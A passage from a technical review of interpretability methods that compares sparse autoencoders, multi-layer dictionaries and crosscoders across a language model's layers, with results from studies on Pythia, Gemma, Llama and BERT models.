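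In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on Pythia-160M. They looked for groups of three features: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the MLP output of layer 8, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the MLP feature on tokens where both it and the layer-7 feature were active. They counted an effect as strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

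Of 262,735 candidate groups, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. The share was 70.2% among the 3,211 groups in which the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, so a high cosine is good evidence of a causal link. But in 88.0% of the groups with strong effects, neither earlier feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target. With a cutoff of 0.4, this share was still 62.1%.

A target feature can have a low cosine with both the residual feature and the MLP feature that activate it, because it may need both contributions to fire. Suppose the target's encoder and decoder directions are both (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and its threshold is 3. The residual feature adds (3, 0, 0) and the MLP feature adds (0, 3, 0). Each raises the target's encoder value by 2, so the target fires when both are present but not when either is removed. Each feature's cosine with the target is only 0.67.

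The result was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked groups between layers 21 and 22. A cutoff of 0.7 missed 53.6% of the strong effects there. In Pythia, they also removed layer-7 features and measured the effect on layer-8 MLP features. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% had a strong effect, so the MLP features depended heavily on what was already in the residual stream.

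## Training one dictionary across all layers

When dictionaries trained separately on two layers disagree, the layers may differ, or the training runs may just have started from different random values. Matching features afterwards cannot distinguish these cases. Training a single dictionary on every layer avoids the problem because each feature has the same index in every layer.

There are two ways to train one dictionary across all layers. A multi-layer SAE gives each feature one direction for all layers and lets its activation vary from layer to layer. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction in each layer, but only one activation per token, which all layers share.

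### The same directions at every layer

The idea goes back to *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which pooled the vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and learned one dictionary for them all. Like an SAE, the dictionary rebuilds each vector from a few directions, but it has no encoder. Instead, a separate optimisation for each vector finds the activations that best balance a small reconstruction error against a small total activation.

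Averaging each feature's 1,000 largest activations at every layer showed where the feature appeared. The averages formed smooth curves across the layers. Some features peaked early and slowly declined, while others grew to a peak in later layers. One early feature responded to the word "left". At layer 0, the tokens that activated it most strongly included "left" in several senses, such as a left hand or the left wing of a party. By layer 4, all of them were the verb meaning to depart. The feature's activation at layer 4 alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

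A later feature picked out converted measurements, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 tokens fitted that description at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. In the earlier layers, the same direction responded to brackets and numbers, which shows that a direction can have different meanings at different layers.

Yun and colleagues concluded that a strong early feature stays in the vector through the final layer, though its weight gradually falls. But their curves cannot show this for any particular token, because the 1,000 strongest tokens may differ from layer to layer.

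#### One token compared with many

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, looked at single tokens. Their multi-layer SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE trained with a token's vector at each layer as a separate example. They trained it on several Pythia models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with 32 active features per vector. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

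For each feature j and token t, they worked out how the activation divides among the layers:

share at layer ℓ = (activation of j on t at layer ℓ) / (sum of its activations on t at all layers).

They then treated these shares as probabilities and calculated the variance of the layer number. The variance is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Suppose a feature is active on two tokens, at layer 4 on the first and at layer 8 on the second. Each token has a variance of 0, but the pooled variance is 4. If the feature is instead equally active at layers 4 and 8 on both tokens, each token has a variance of 4, and the pooled variance is also 4.

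The real features were much closer to the first case. When Lawson and colleagues pooled 10 million tokens, the average variance for one feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, so most features appeared at a wide range of layers. But for a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's pooled variance. A typical feature was active at only one or a few layers on any given token, and those layers varied from token to token.

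TopK may account for some of this, since a feature drops out of a layer as soon as 32 others have larger values there. The direction that represents the same content may also change from one layer to the next. If a feature's direction turns by 60 degrees between layers 5 and 10, a dictionary with fixed directions needs at least two entries for it, and each will look short-lived.

Lawson and colleagues tested this second explanation with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates a layer's vectors into the coordinates of the final layer. They applied it before the encoder and inverted it after the decoder. Features became active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the pooled spread fell to around 40%, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This doesn't rule out the possibility that feature directions turn from layer to layer. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's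 final prediction from an earlier layer, so it may not line up individual features.

#### Choosing one layer per token

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses shared directions, but its method, RouteSAE, encodes only one layer for each token. A small router adds up the token's vectors from the middle half of the model's layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get one score per layer, and turns the scores into probabilities. RouteSAE then takes the vector from the most probable layer, multiplies it by that layer's probability so that training can adjust the router, and passes the result to a shared TopK SAE.

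On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, RouteSAE produced 22.5% more interpretable features than an ordinary SAE trained at layer 11, and GPT-4o rated them 22.3% higher for interpretability. A version that chose layers at random also got higher ratings than the single-layer SAEs, and it sometimes produced a larger number of interpretable features than RouteSAE. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from training on several layers rather than from learned routing.

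RouteSAE cannot show whether a feature persists from one layer to the next on the same token, because it never encodes the token at both. Shi and colleagues say the method is not yet optimised for finding cross-layer features.

### The crosscoder: one activation, many directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research update they describe as preliminary. They contrast the crosscoder, which matches features across layers by the data they activate on, with Yun and colleagues' dictionary, which matches them by direction.

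A crosscoder takes a token's vectors x₁, …, x_L from all L layers and computes one list of activations:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b).

It then reconstructs each layer from that list, with a separate decoder for each:

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ f + c_ℓ.

Feature i therefore has L decoder directions, one in each D_ℓ. Their lengths can differ, and if the length is near zero at a layer, the feature contributes almost nothing there.

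The training loss adds up the errors at all layers and includes a sparsity penalty. If d_iℓ is the decoder direction of feature i at layer ℓ,

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i1‖ + ‖d_i2‖ + … + ‖d_iL‖).

Summing the lengths in the penalty is a deliberate choice. With λ = 1, a feature with an activation of 2 and directions of length one at four layers has a penalty of 2 × 4 = 8. Four separate SAE features with activations of 2 would also have a total penalty of 8, so merging them into one doesn't reduce the penalty, but it frees three dictionary entries for other uses.

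Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating the four directions as one long vector. Its length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so the penalty would be only 4, and the penalty per layer would fall as a feature covered more layers. They avoided this version in their experiments because its losses are not comparable with those of ordinary SAEs and because it is worse at finding features specific to particular layers. However, it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features across the whole model.

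#### Why a feature might need several layers

One motivation for crosscoders is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers represent a feature jointly. Since every layer adds its output to the same running vector, two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel. A model with more layers than a computation has steps can split one step between, for example, layers 5 and 6. A dictionary trained on either layer's output would then capture only part of the feature.

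The other motivation is that features persist across layers. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example with five consecutive layers, numbered here from 1 to 5. Features A and B are present from layer 1. The MLPs in layers 3 and 4 combine them into a feature C, which might be active only when both A and B are. All three features are still present at layer 5.

| Layer | Features that a separate SAE would find |
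|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, B, C |

Separate SAEs would find 13 features. Their causal diagram would need ten arrows to show features persisting from one layer to the next, plus two arrows into C at each of the two layers that compute it. An ideal crosscoder would find three features, and its diagram would have two arrows, from A to C and from B to C.

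If a feature at layer 10 depends on one that the crosscoder reads at layer 1, the simpler diagram lets researchers link the two directly, without following copies through the layers in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's own causal structure. For example, if layer 6 strengthens the earlier feature, a direct arrow from layer 1 to layer 10 leaves out that step.

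#### Causal and acausal versions

The jump makes sense only if features depend on earlier layers alone. The basic crosscoder doesn't meet this condition because its encoder reads every layer. A feature could be active because of something the model computed at layer 17 and still help to reconstruct layer 2. Lindsey and colleagues therefore distinguish three versions of the crosscoder.

| Version | What a feature reads | What it reconstructs or predicts |
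|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | The same layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only activations that the model computes afterwards |

Barez and colleagues use a broader definition in which a causal crosscoder may read from several layers, as long as none is later than the one being reconstructed. The cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs, is strictly causal. Strictly causal crosscoders like this cannot capture what attention computes, so Lindsey and colleagues suggested combining them with other methods, for example by using the attention pattern from the actual prompt.

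### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They scaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally and used the same sparsity coefficient for both methods.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. The layers evidently have a lot of linearly related content, which the crosscoder can represent once instead of up to 18 times.

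When both methods got the same amount of compute, however, the SAEs did better than the crosscoder. Every crosscoder feature needs weights at every layer, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each, or 180,000 in total. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The crosscoder did far better than the SAEs on a third measure, which compares reconstruction error with the total number of active features across the whole model. Part of the advantage comes from how features are counted, because a feature present at all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and 18 times for the SAEs. This count is relevant to someone who wants a short description of the model, but not to someone studying a single layer.

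The team tried two designs intended to use less compute. Restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers gave results between those of SAEs and a full crosscoder, and no window size offered a particularly good tradeoff. A weakly causal crosscoder was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one and slightly less efficient than the SAEs. It needed a dictionary three to four times larger to match the acausal crosscoder's performance.

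#### Where features peak and how they turn

To see which layers the features were in, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the length of the decoder direction at each layer for 50 randomly chosen features. For most features, the length peaked at one layer and decreased on either side. The decrease was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features had substantial lengths at most or all layers.

A gradual rise is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but it could also mean that one layer creates a feature and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues think that distinguishing the two would take further work, ideally tracing the circuits.

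The features' directions changed from layer to layer, which Lindsey and colleagues call feature drift. Most features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still turned substantially, even across layers where the features' vectors remained long. One feature kept a fairly steady direction wherever it was present, while another was present throughout the model but turned quickly. If the layers merely passed a feature along, its direction would stay fixed, so the researchers conclude that the layers do more than that.

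Drift is a problem for multi-layer SAEs, which would split a feature into several if its direction changes across layers. Crosscoders may instead merge two different features that always occur together, like the copied features C and D in the earlier matching example, because they group features by when they activate.

#### Before and after an MLP

Lindsey and colleagues also used a crosscoder to look inside a single layer. Its features read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output. For each feature, we can calculate the share of its decoder length that lies on the output side:

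share = ‖d_output‖ / (‖d_before‖ + ‖d_output‖).

The shares formed three clear groups. Features with a share near 0 existed only before the MLP. Those with a share near 1 appeared only in its output, so the MLP had newly computed them. The rest were present both before the MLP and in its output.

Because the encoder reads only the vector before the MLP, researchers can also calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a new feature. They take the dot product of the new feature's encoder direction with the earlier feature's decoder direction, then multiply by the earlier feature's activation. One new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw this pattern, in which features for specific instances contribute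 to a feature for a more general concept, but they did not measure how common it is.

Features that appear both before the MLP and in its output could explain drift, because their directions in the two places were only weakly similar on average. Suppose a feature's direction is (1, 0) and the MLP adds the same feature along (0, 0.5). The sum points along (1, 0.5), about 27 degrees from the original direction, even though the MLP added no new feature. Similar additions over a few layers could rotate the direction by a large angle.

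### Do crosscoder features really span layers?

Decoder lengths are the usual evidence that a crosscoder feature spans many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) challenged this evidence in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B) and measured each feature's spread across layers in two ways.

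Norm coherence uses the decoder. If N_ℓ is the length of the feature's decoder direction at layer ℓ,

norm coherence = (N₁ + N₂ + … + N₈) / (largest N_ℓ).

This is 1 if the feature has only one non-zero direction and 8 if all eight are equally long.

Functional coherence measures what makes the feature active. The experimenters replace one layer's vector with zeros at the crosscoder's input, leave the other seven unchanged, and record the relative change in the feature's activation. If S_ℓ is the average size of this change for layer ℓ,

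functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (largest S_ℓ).

This too is usually between 1 and 8. On Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was about 2.

The two can differ this much because they describe different halves of the crosscoder. Suppose a feature's eight decoder directions all have length one, so its norm coherence is 8. On some token, its encoder value is 12, of which 6 comes from the first layer, 3 from the second and 0.5 from each of the other six. Removing the first layer halves the activation, removing the second lowers it by a quarter, and removing any other lowers it by 1/24. If the other tokens are similar, the functional coherence is

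(1/2 + 1/4 + 6 × 1/24) / (1/2) = 2.

The training loss does not penalize this. The decoder must reconstruct all eight layers, and because the layers have much in common, a useful feature will often have a sizeable decoder direction at each one. The encoder only has to detect whether the feature is present, and one layer may be enough for that.

#### Factorised weights and random masking

Demou and colleagues attribute the problem to two properties of the standard crosscoder. Its weights at different layers are independent of each other, and training does not penalize it for relying on a single layer. Their version, the fmxcoder, changes both properties.

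First, it ties the layers' weights together. The encoder weights form a three-dimensional block, with one number for each coordinate j, feature i and layer ℓ. In the simpler of two variants, each number is a sum of products:

E[j, i, ℓ] = Σ_r W[j, r] × U[i, r] × V[ℓ, r].

For each r, W contains a direction and V contains a pattern of strengths across the layers. All features share these patterns, and U sets how much of each one a feature uses. Adjusting a feature's entry in U therefore changes its weights at several layers at once. The main experiments used a more flexible variant, called a tensor ring, in which the same layer pattern can affect features differently. The decoder has the same structure.

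Second, during training, it randomly replaces each layer's input with zeros, usually with a probability of 5%, but still has to reconstruct all eight original vectors. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is zeroed out, so training favors features that draw on several layers.

Tying the weights alone left functional coherence at about 2, and so did masking a standard crosscoder. Doing both roughly doubled it.

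Demou and colleagues also tested how well single features could identify categories such as a text's language, topic or sentiment. For each category, they chose the feature that best distinguished it from the others on training examples, then scored that feature on new examples. The table gives the average F1 score over six sets of tasks.

| Language model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Tied weights only | Tied weights and masking |
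|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Fmxcoders also had 25% to 50% lower reconstruction error than standard crosscoders. In Gemma 2 2B, however, their error was still higher than that of separate SAEs (2.07 with masking, compared with 1.58).

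The features also looked more meaningful. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, features with high functional coherence responded to US states and cities, words for negative emotions, or verbs of advocacy. Features with the lowest coherence responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. GPT-4o-mini judged that 3,319 of the features represented a meaningful concept, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. For GPT-2 small, the counts were 2,045 and 160. Demou and colleagues caution that the judge does not always make this distinction reliably.

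Training took up to 10% longer, and the method adds two settings to choose, the masking probability and the size of the factors. The results come from one training run per variant, and nobody has tested the method on the full depth of a model.

#### Finding shared features or creating them

The functional coherence measure replaces one layer's input with zeros, as masking does during training. An fmxcoder trained to handle missing layers should therefore score higher regardless of the language model, so the rise in functional coherence is not strong evidence that fmxcoders describe the language model better.

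The other results don't clearly favor spread either. Tied weights without masking gave the best F1 scores on all four models, even though functional coherence stayed at about 2 in Pythia-410M. Adding masking lowered the F1 scores by 5 to 9 points. The judge's ratings are harder to interpret because Demou and colleagues compared only the masked version with the standard crosscoder, so tied weights alone might have produced much of the gain in ratings.

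On Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% doubled functional coherence to about 4 but increased reconstruction error by only about 5%. Dictionaries with quite different amounts of spread can therefore describe the same activations almost equally well, so reconstruction error cannot determine which amount is right.

Low functional coherence also doesn't show that a feature is missing from the other layers. A weakly causal crosscoder reads each feature from a single layer, so every feature has a functional coherence of 1 by design, yet can help reconstruct every later layer. Demou and colleagues do establish that decoder lengths alone are poor evidence of how many layers a feature draws on.

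Masking still reveals something about the network, because an encoder can only learn to recover a feature from other layers if they contain information about it. But this information need not be the feature itself. A layer that represents "Paris" and "Lyon" may allow the crosscoder to predict a feature for French cities before the model has computed one.

The original sparsity penalty can create the opposite illusion through shrinkage, making a feature look absent from a layer where it is weakly present. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers a feature's contribution at each layer by 0.5, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, or to zero if the contribution is below 0.5. A feature that contributes 0.4 at a layer would therefore have a decoder length of zero there.

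*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) documents a similar problem in crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers. The penalty made some features that both models share look specific to the chat model. In an independently trained crosscoder with 16,384 features, 265 looked specific to the chat model. Many of these showed signs of the problem, but some behaved differently from the shared features.

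A more direct test would be to remove a feature from the language model at one layer and measure the effect on later layers. This is hard to do with crosscoders, which Shi and colleagues criticise for offering no practical way to adjust a feature at a chosen layer. Subtracting the feature's contribution at all eight layers would remove the same content from later layers several times, because the residual stream carries each subtraction forward.

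### How crosscoder features interact

Even a crosscoder that correctly identifies every feature does not explain how the MLPs combine them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses compact proofs to try to measure how much this leaves unexplained. We can always prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every example. If we understand the model's mechanism, we should be able to prove a similar result with less computation, so we can measure our understanding by how short the proof is and how close its bound is to the model's actual performance.

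The study shows how to build such a proof from an acausal crosscoder. It bounds the gap between the true activations and the reconstruction one layer at a time:

error at layer ℓ ≤ K_ℓ × (error at layer ℓ − 1) + transition error at layer ℓ.

K_ℓ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The transition error is the difference between the layer's output when given the previous reconstruction and the crosscoder's next reconstruction. Part of this error arises because features interact.

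In an MLP, features interact at the neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 4 from feature A and −3 from feature B. Alone, A would produce an output of 4 and B an output of 0, for a total of 4. Together, they give the neuron an input of 1, so its output is 1, which we could not predict by adding the outputs each feature produces alone.

The proof approximates each neuron by its dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on a given token. The interaction metric measures what this approximation leaves out. For each other feature, it multiplies the size of the feature's contribution to the neuron's input by the length of the neuron's output weight vector.

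The main experiments used a crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. On average, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron.

Penalizing these other contributions during crosscoder training raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 80% increased the loss by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the loss by about 25%. The features remained about as easy for GPT-4o to explain.

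The team then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron of the second layer and measured how well the language model still predicted text. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But a strong penalty roughly halved the performance of the full reconstruction. The language model was the same throughout, so the simpler interactions partly result from how the crosscoder divides up the activations, much like the wider spread in fmxcoders.

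The metric can also identify features that work together. Pairs with high cosine similarity were mostly near-duplicates, while strongly interacting pairs often had different meanings, such as an adjective and its context. Grouping features by interaction strength gave 73 clusters. Given examples from a cluster and five candidate features, GPT-4o picked the one that belonged 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

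The results are still weak as proofs. The study obtains a meaningful bound for a single MLP but not for a whole model, and it has no complete metric for attention or layer normalisation. Even with all features kept, the share of performance that the reconstructions recovered fell with depth, from over 90% at the first layer to 13% at the last.

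## What the maps show about early, middle and late layers

Researchers often say that a language model's early layers represent words, its middle layers represent concepts, and its late layers predict the next token. Several methods that don't rely on feature descriptions support the claims about early and late layers. The evidence for the claim about middle layers is weaker, and much of it depends on labels that another language model wrote.

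### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed a more detailed version without using dictionaries. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which typically kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well. The team also applied the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's vector by the unembedding as if it came from the last layer and so gives an intermediate prediction. They suggested four stages with fuzzy boundaries:

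| Stage | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention goes more to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Simple classifiers extract more information from the vectors, but the intermediate prediction hardly approaches the final one |
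| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes obsolete features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them in the last few layers |

Lad and colleagues left tests with sparse autoencoders to future work. Later dictionary studies support the third stage well and partly support the first two. They provide almost no evidence about the fourth because they mostly look for tokens a feature promotes rather than tokens it suppresses.

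### Input tokens early, output tokens late

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features with tokens using only weights. The dot product of a feature's encoder direction with each token's embedding shows which input tokens tend to activate it. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding shows which output tokens it promotes. A feature passes the input or output test if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoffs are the medians at one reference layer, so the trend across layers is more informative than the exact percentages of features that pass.

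In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that passed the input test was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share that passed the output test started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both tests gave high shares in the early and late layers and low shares in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding. A direction that matches a token's embedding therefore also matches its unembedding, so these weights cannot show whether the feature relates to the model's input or its output.

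In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated the two roles by running the model. They sampled 100 features per layer from the 16K Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same two models. Their input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder direction promotes most. Their output score measures how much strong activation of the feature raises the probability of those 20 tokens after the prompt "In my experience,". In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed.

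One layer-8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Steering with it had little useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". One layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

Liu and Deng also checked the output side causally. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama, they removed features that had passed their test and measured the change in the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the token each feature promoted most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with between 0.02 and 0.13 for features of matched size that had failed the test.

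These results show that early features respond to tokens, but not that early layers join tokens into words (detokenization). *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides better evidence for detokenization, from copying activations between matched runs of Llama 2 7B. It locates the joining of English words at layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece's embedding.

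### Single-token features and the first break

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for those that fire on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". Their main definition uses the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly. The second-highest activation must be at least 30% below the highest, at least 60% of the tokens must be forms of the same word, and the token must begin a word.

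In GPT-2 small, 364 features met this definition, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0, the first layer. Layer 1 had 17, and no later layer had more than four.

Single-token features seem to be spread much more evenly over Gemma 2 2B's layers, but Cho and colleagues used a different test to count them. It selects features whose decoder direction is much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's, and it keeps at most the top 1% of each layer. With 16,384 features per layer, the cap is about 164. Several early layers came close to it, so the counts would not show any larger concentration there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same test found 2,872 features, 60% of them in the first six of 32 layers, even though layer 1 had reached the cap.

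Cho and colleagues also checked how many features had a match in the next layer's dictionary, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. The table shows the share of features without a match.

| Transition | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | Under 5% |

A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so this is a lenient test, which makes the first break more striking than the later stability. Cho and colleagues link the break to layer 0 encoding which token is present, before attention brings in information from other tokens.

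A second measure compares the 50 main directions of each dictionary as a group. The measure is 1 if the two groups span the same space and 0 if their spaces are perpendicular. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.26 for the first transition and typically above 0.9 afterwards. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.23 for the first transition, between 0.34 and 0.42 for the next four, and 0.51 on average after that. Although most of Gemma's later features had a match by the lenient test, the dictionary's main directions kept changing.

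Single-token features persisted across the first break better than other features. In GPT-2 small, their similarity to layer-1 features was 10.7 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.0 for the rest. The most persistent pairs between layers 5 and 6 were mostly features for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott", and their descriptions included the same name at both layers.

### Removing single-token features

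To test whether these features matter, Cho and colleagues subtracted each one wherever it fired and measured the change in its token's logit. They did this at every layer for seven combinations of model and dictionary, 208 layers in all. In 178 of them, the logit fell significantly more than when they subtracted randomly chosen features of similar strength.

Each feature fires on its word in the input, but the logit is for that word coming next, and a word like "Manhattan" seldom follows itself. The test therefore shows that the feature affects the output, but not that correct predictions depend on it.

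In the Gemma models, removal had a larger effect in later layers. Two of these models have both Gemma Scope dictionaries and community dictionaries that use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

| Model and dictionary | Mean logit change, first quarter of layers | Mean logit change, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
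| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |

Early removals, by contrast, caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption to the intermediate predictions of later layers. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features support later processing while late features shape the output directly. But much of the difference could arise simply because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, the first six layers have an average of 22.5 layers after them and the last six have an average of 2.5, a ratio of nine.

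Llama-3.1-8B does not follow the Gemma pattern. The effect on the logit was largest at layer 1 (−1.83), varied between −0.28 and −0.99 from layer 2 to layer 29, and was −0.11 at layer 30. One likely reason is that the test selects features by their similarity to the *input* embeddings. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output, so the test also finds late features that promote a token. Llama uses separate matrices, so a late feature that predicts "hair" doesn't have to resemble the input embedding of "hair".

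### Differences between dictionary families

Cho and colleagues also report that the effect of removing a feature depends on the family of dictionaries. With Llama Scope dictionaries, the token's rank in the logit lens at the same layer stayed within twice its earlier rank for 96% to 98% of features. With Gemma Scope dictionaries, this was true of 62% to 71% of features on Gemma 2 and 91% on Gemma 3 1B. Removing features disturbed at least one later layer for 92% to 100% of starting layers in the Gemma models, compared with 31% to 34% in the two Llama-based models. Cho and colleagues describe the Llama Scope features as locally redundant, meaning that other features make up for their loss.

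This reading is doubtful. In this comparison, Llama Scope dictionaries exist only for Llama-type models, so the cause may be the language model. Removal also lowered the final logit much more in Llama-3.1-8B than in the Gemma models (a median change of −0.37, compared with −0.002 for Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope), which is odd if the Llama features are redundant. The rank test may be easy to pass in Llama-3.1-8B, because a token that the logit lens ranks 20,000th can fall to 40,000th and still count as recovered.

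Comparisons within one model are more convincing. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features that represent the same token at the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK feature changed the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the logit for "al", as in "et al.", fell by 2.72 with one dictionary and 0.38 with the other.

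The sparsifying function alone does not explain such differences. In 142 matched pairs from equally wide community dictionaries at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU features affected more places than TopK features (311 compared with 200). The type of token also matters. BatchTopK and Gemma Scope features disturbed about the same number of later layers in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics, but in only 29% of pairs for function words.

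### The evidence for concepts in the middle

Arad and colleagues found that features in Gemma's middle layers had both low input scores and low output scores. Liu and Deng found that features in the middle layers also have the greatest influence on the next layer's attention. Both results are consistent with features that represent abstract concepts, but features that mix several meanings would also have low input and output scores. Researchers have to identify the concepts to show that the middle layers contain them.

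Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, tried to do this for academic subjects in Pythia-12B. They ran about 26,000 exam questions through the model and kept only the vector at each question's last token. Their dictionaries had 512 features, a tenth of the vector's length, with only one active at a time. A language model wrote a label for each feature from ten examples, then used the label to predict which of ten new texts activated the feature. They kept labels with an F1 score above 0.9. If five of the ten texts were correct, a label could pass with one false positive but not with a missed text.

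Sawmya and colleagues then applied dictionaries from a few layers to all the others. The dictionaries from layers 0 and 2 were highly active in the early layers, much less active in the middle, and partly active again at the last layer. Those from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layer, while the one from layer 30 stayed active through the upper layers. The researchers interpret the return of early features as a link between early and late meanings, and suggest that both the early and late layers may capture details of particular tokens.

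The second explanation fits the U-shaped curves in Gemma better. An old direction that becomes active again also may not have the same meaning, as the changing features in Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary showed. The labels are weak evidence for academic concepts, since the best matches for biology included "Human-related Processes" and one for history was "Comparative Analysis". The flow graphs described earlier raise a similar concern because they rely on generated descriptions to show how a concept changes through the layers.

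Better evidence comes from properties that researchers can check without such labels. By layer 4, the BERT feature for "left" picked out the verb, which Yun and colleagues could verify against grammatical annotations. Researchers can also check language. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), early layers process text in ways specific to the input language, middle layers share a representation across languages, and late layers specialise again in the output language. Changing a small set of late features can make a model answer in a different language from the prompt. These findings support a shared middle stage, but they do not show that every middle-layer feature represents a concept.

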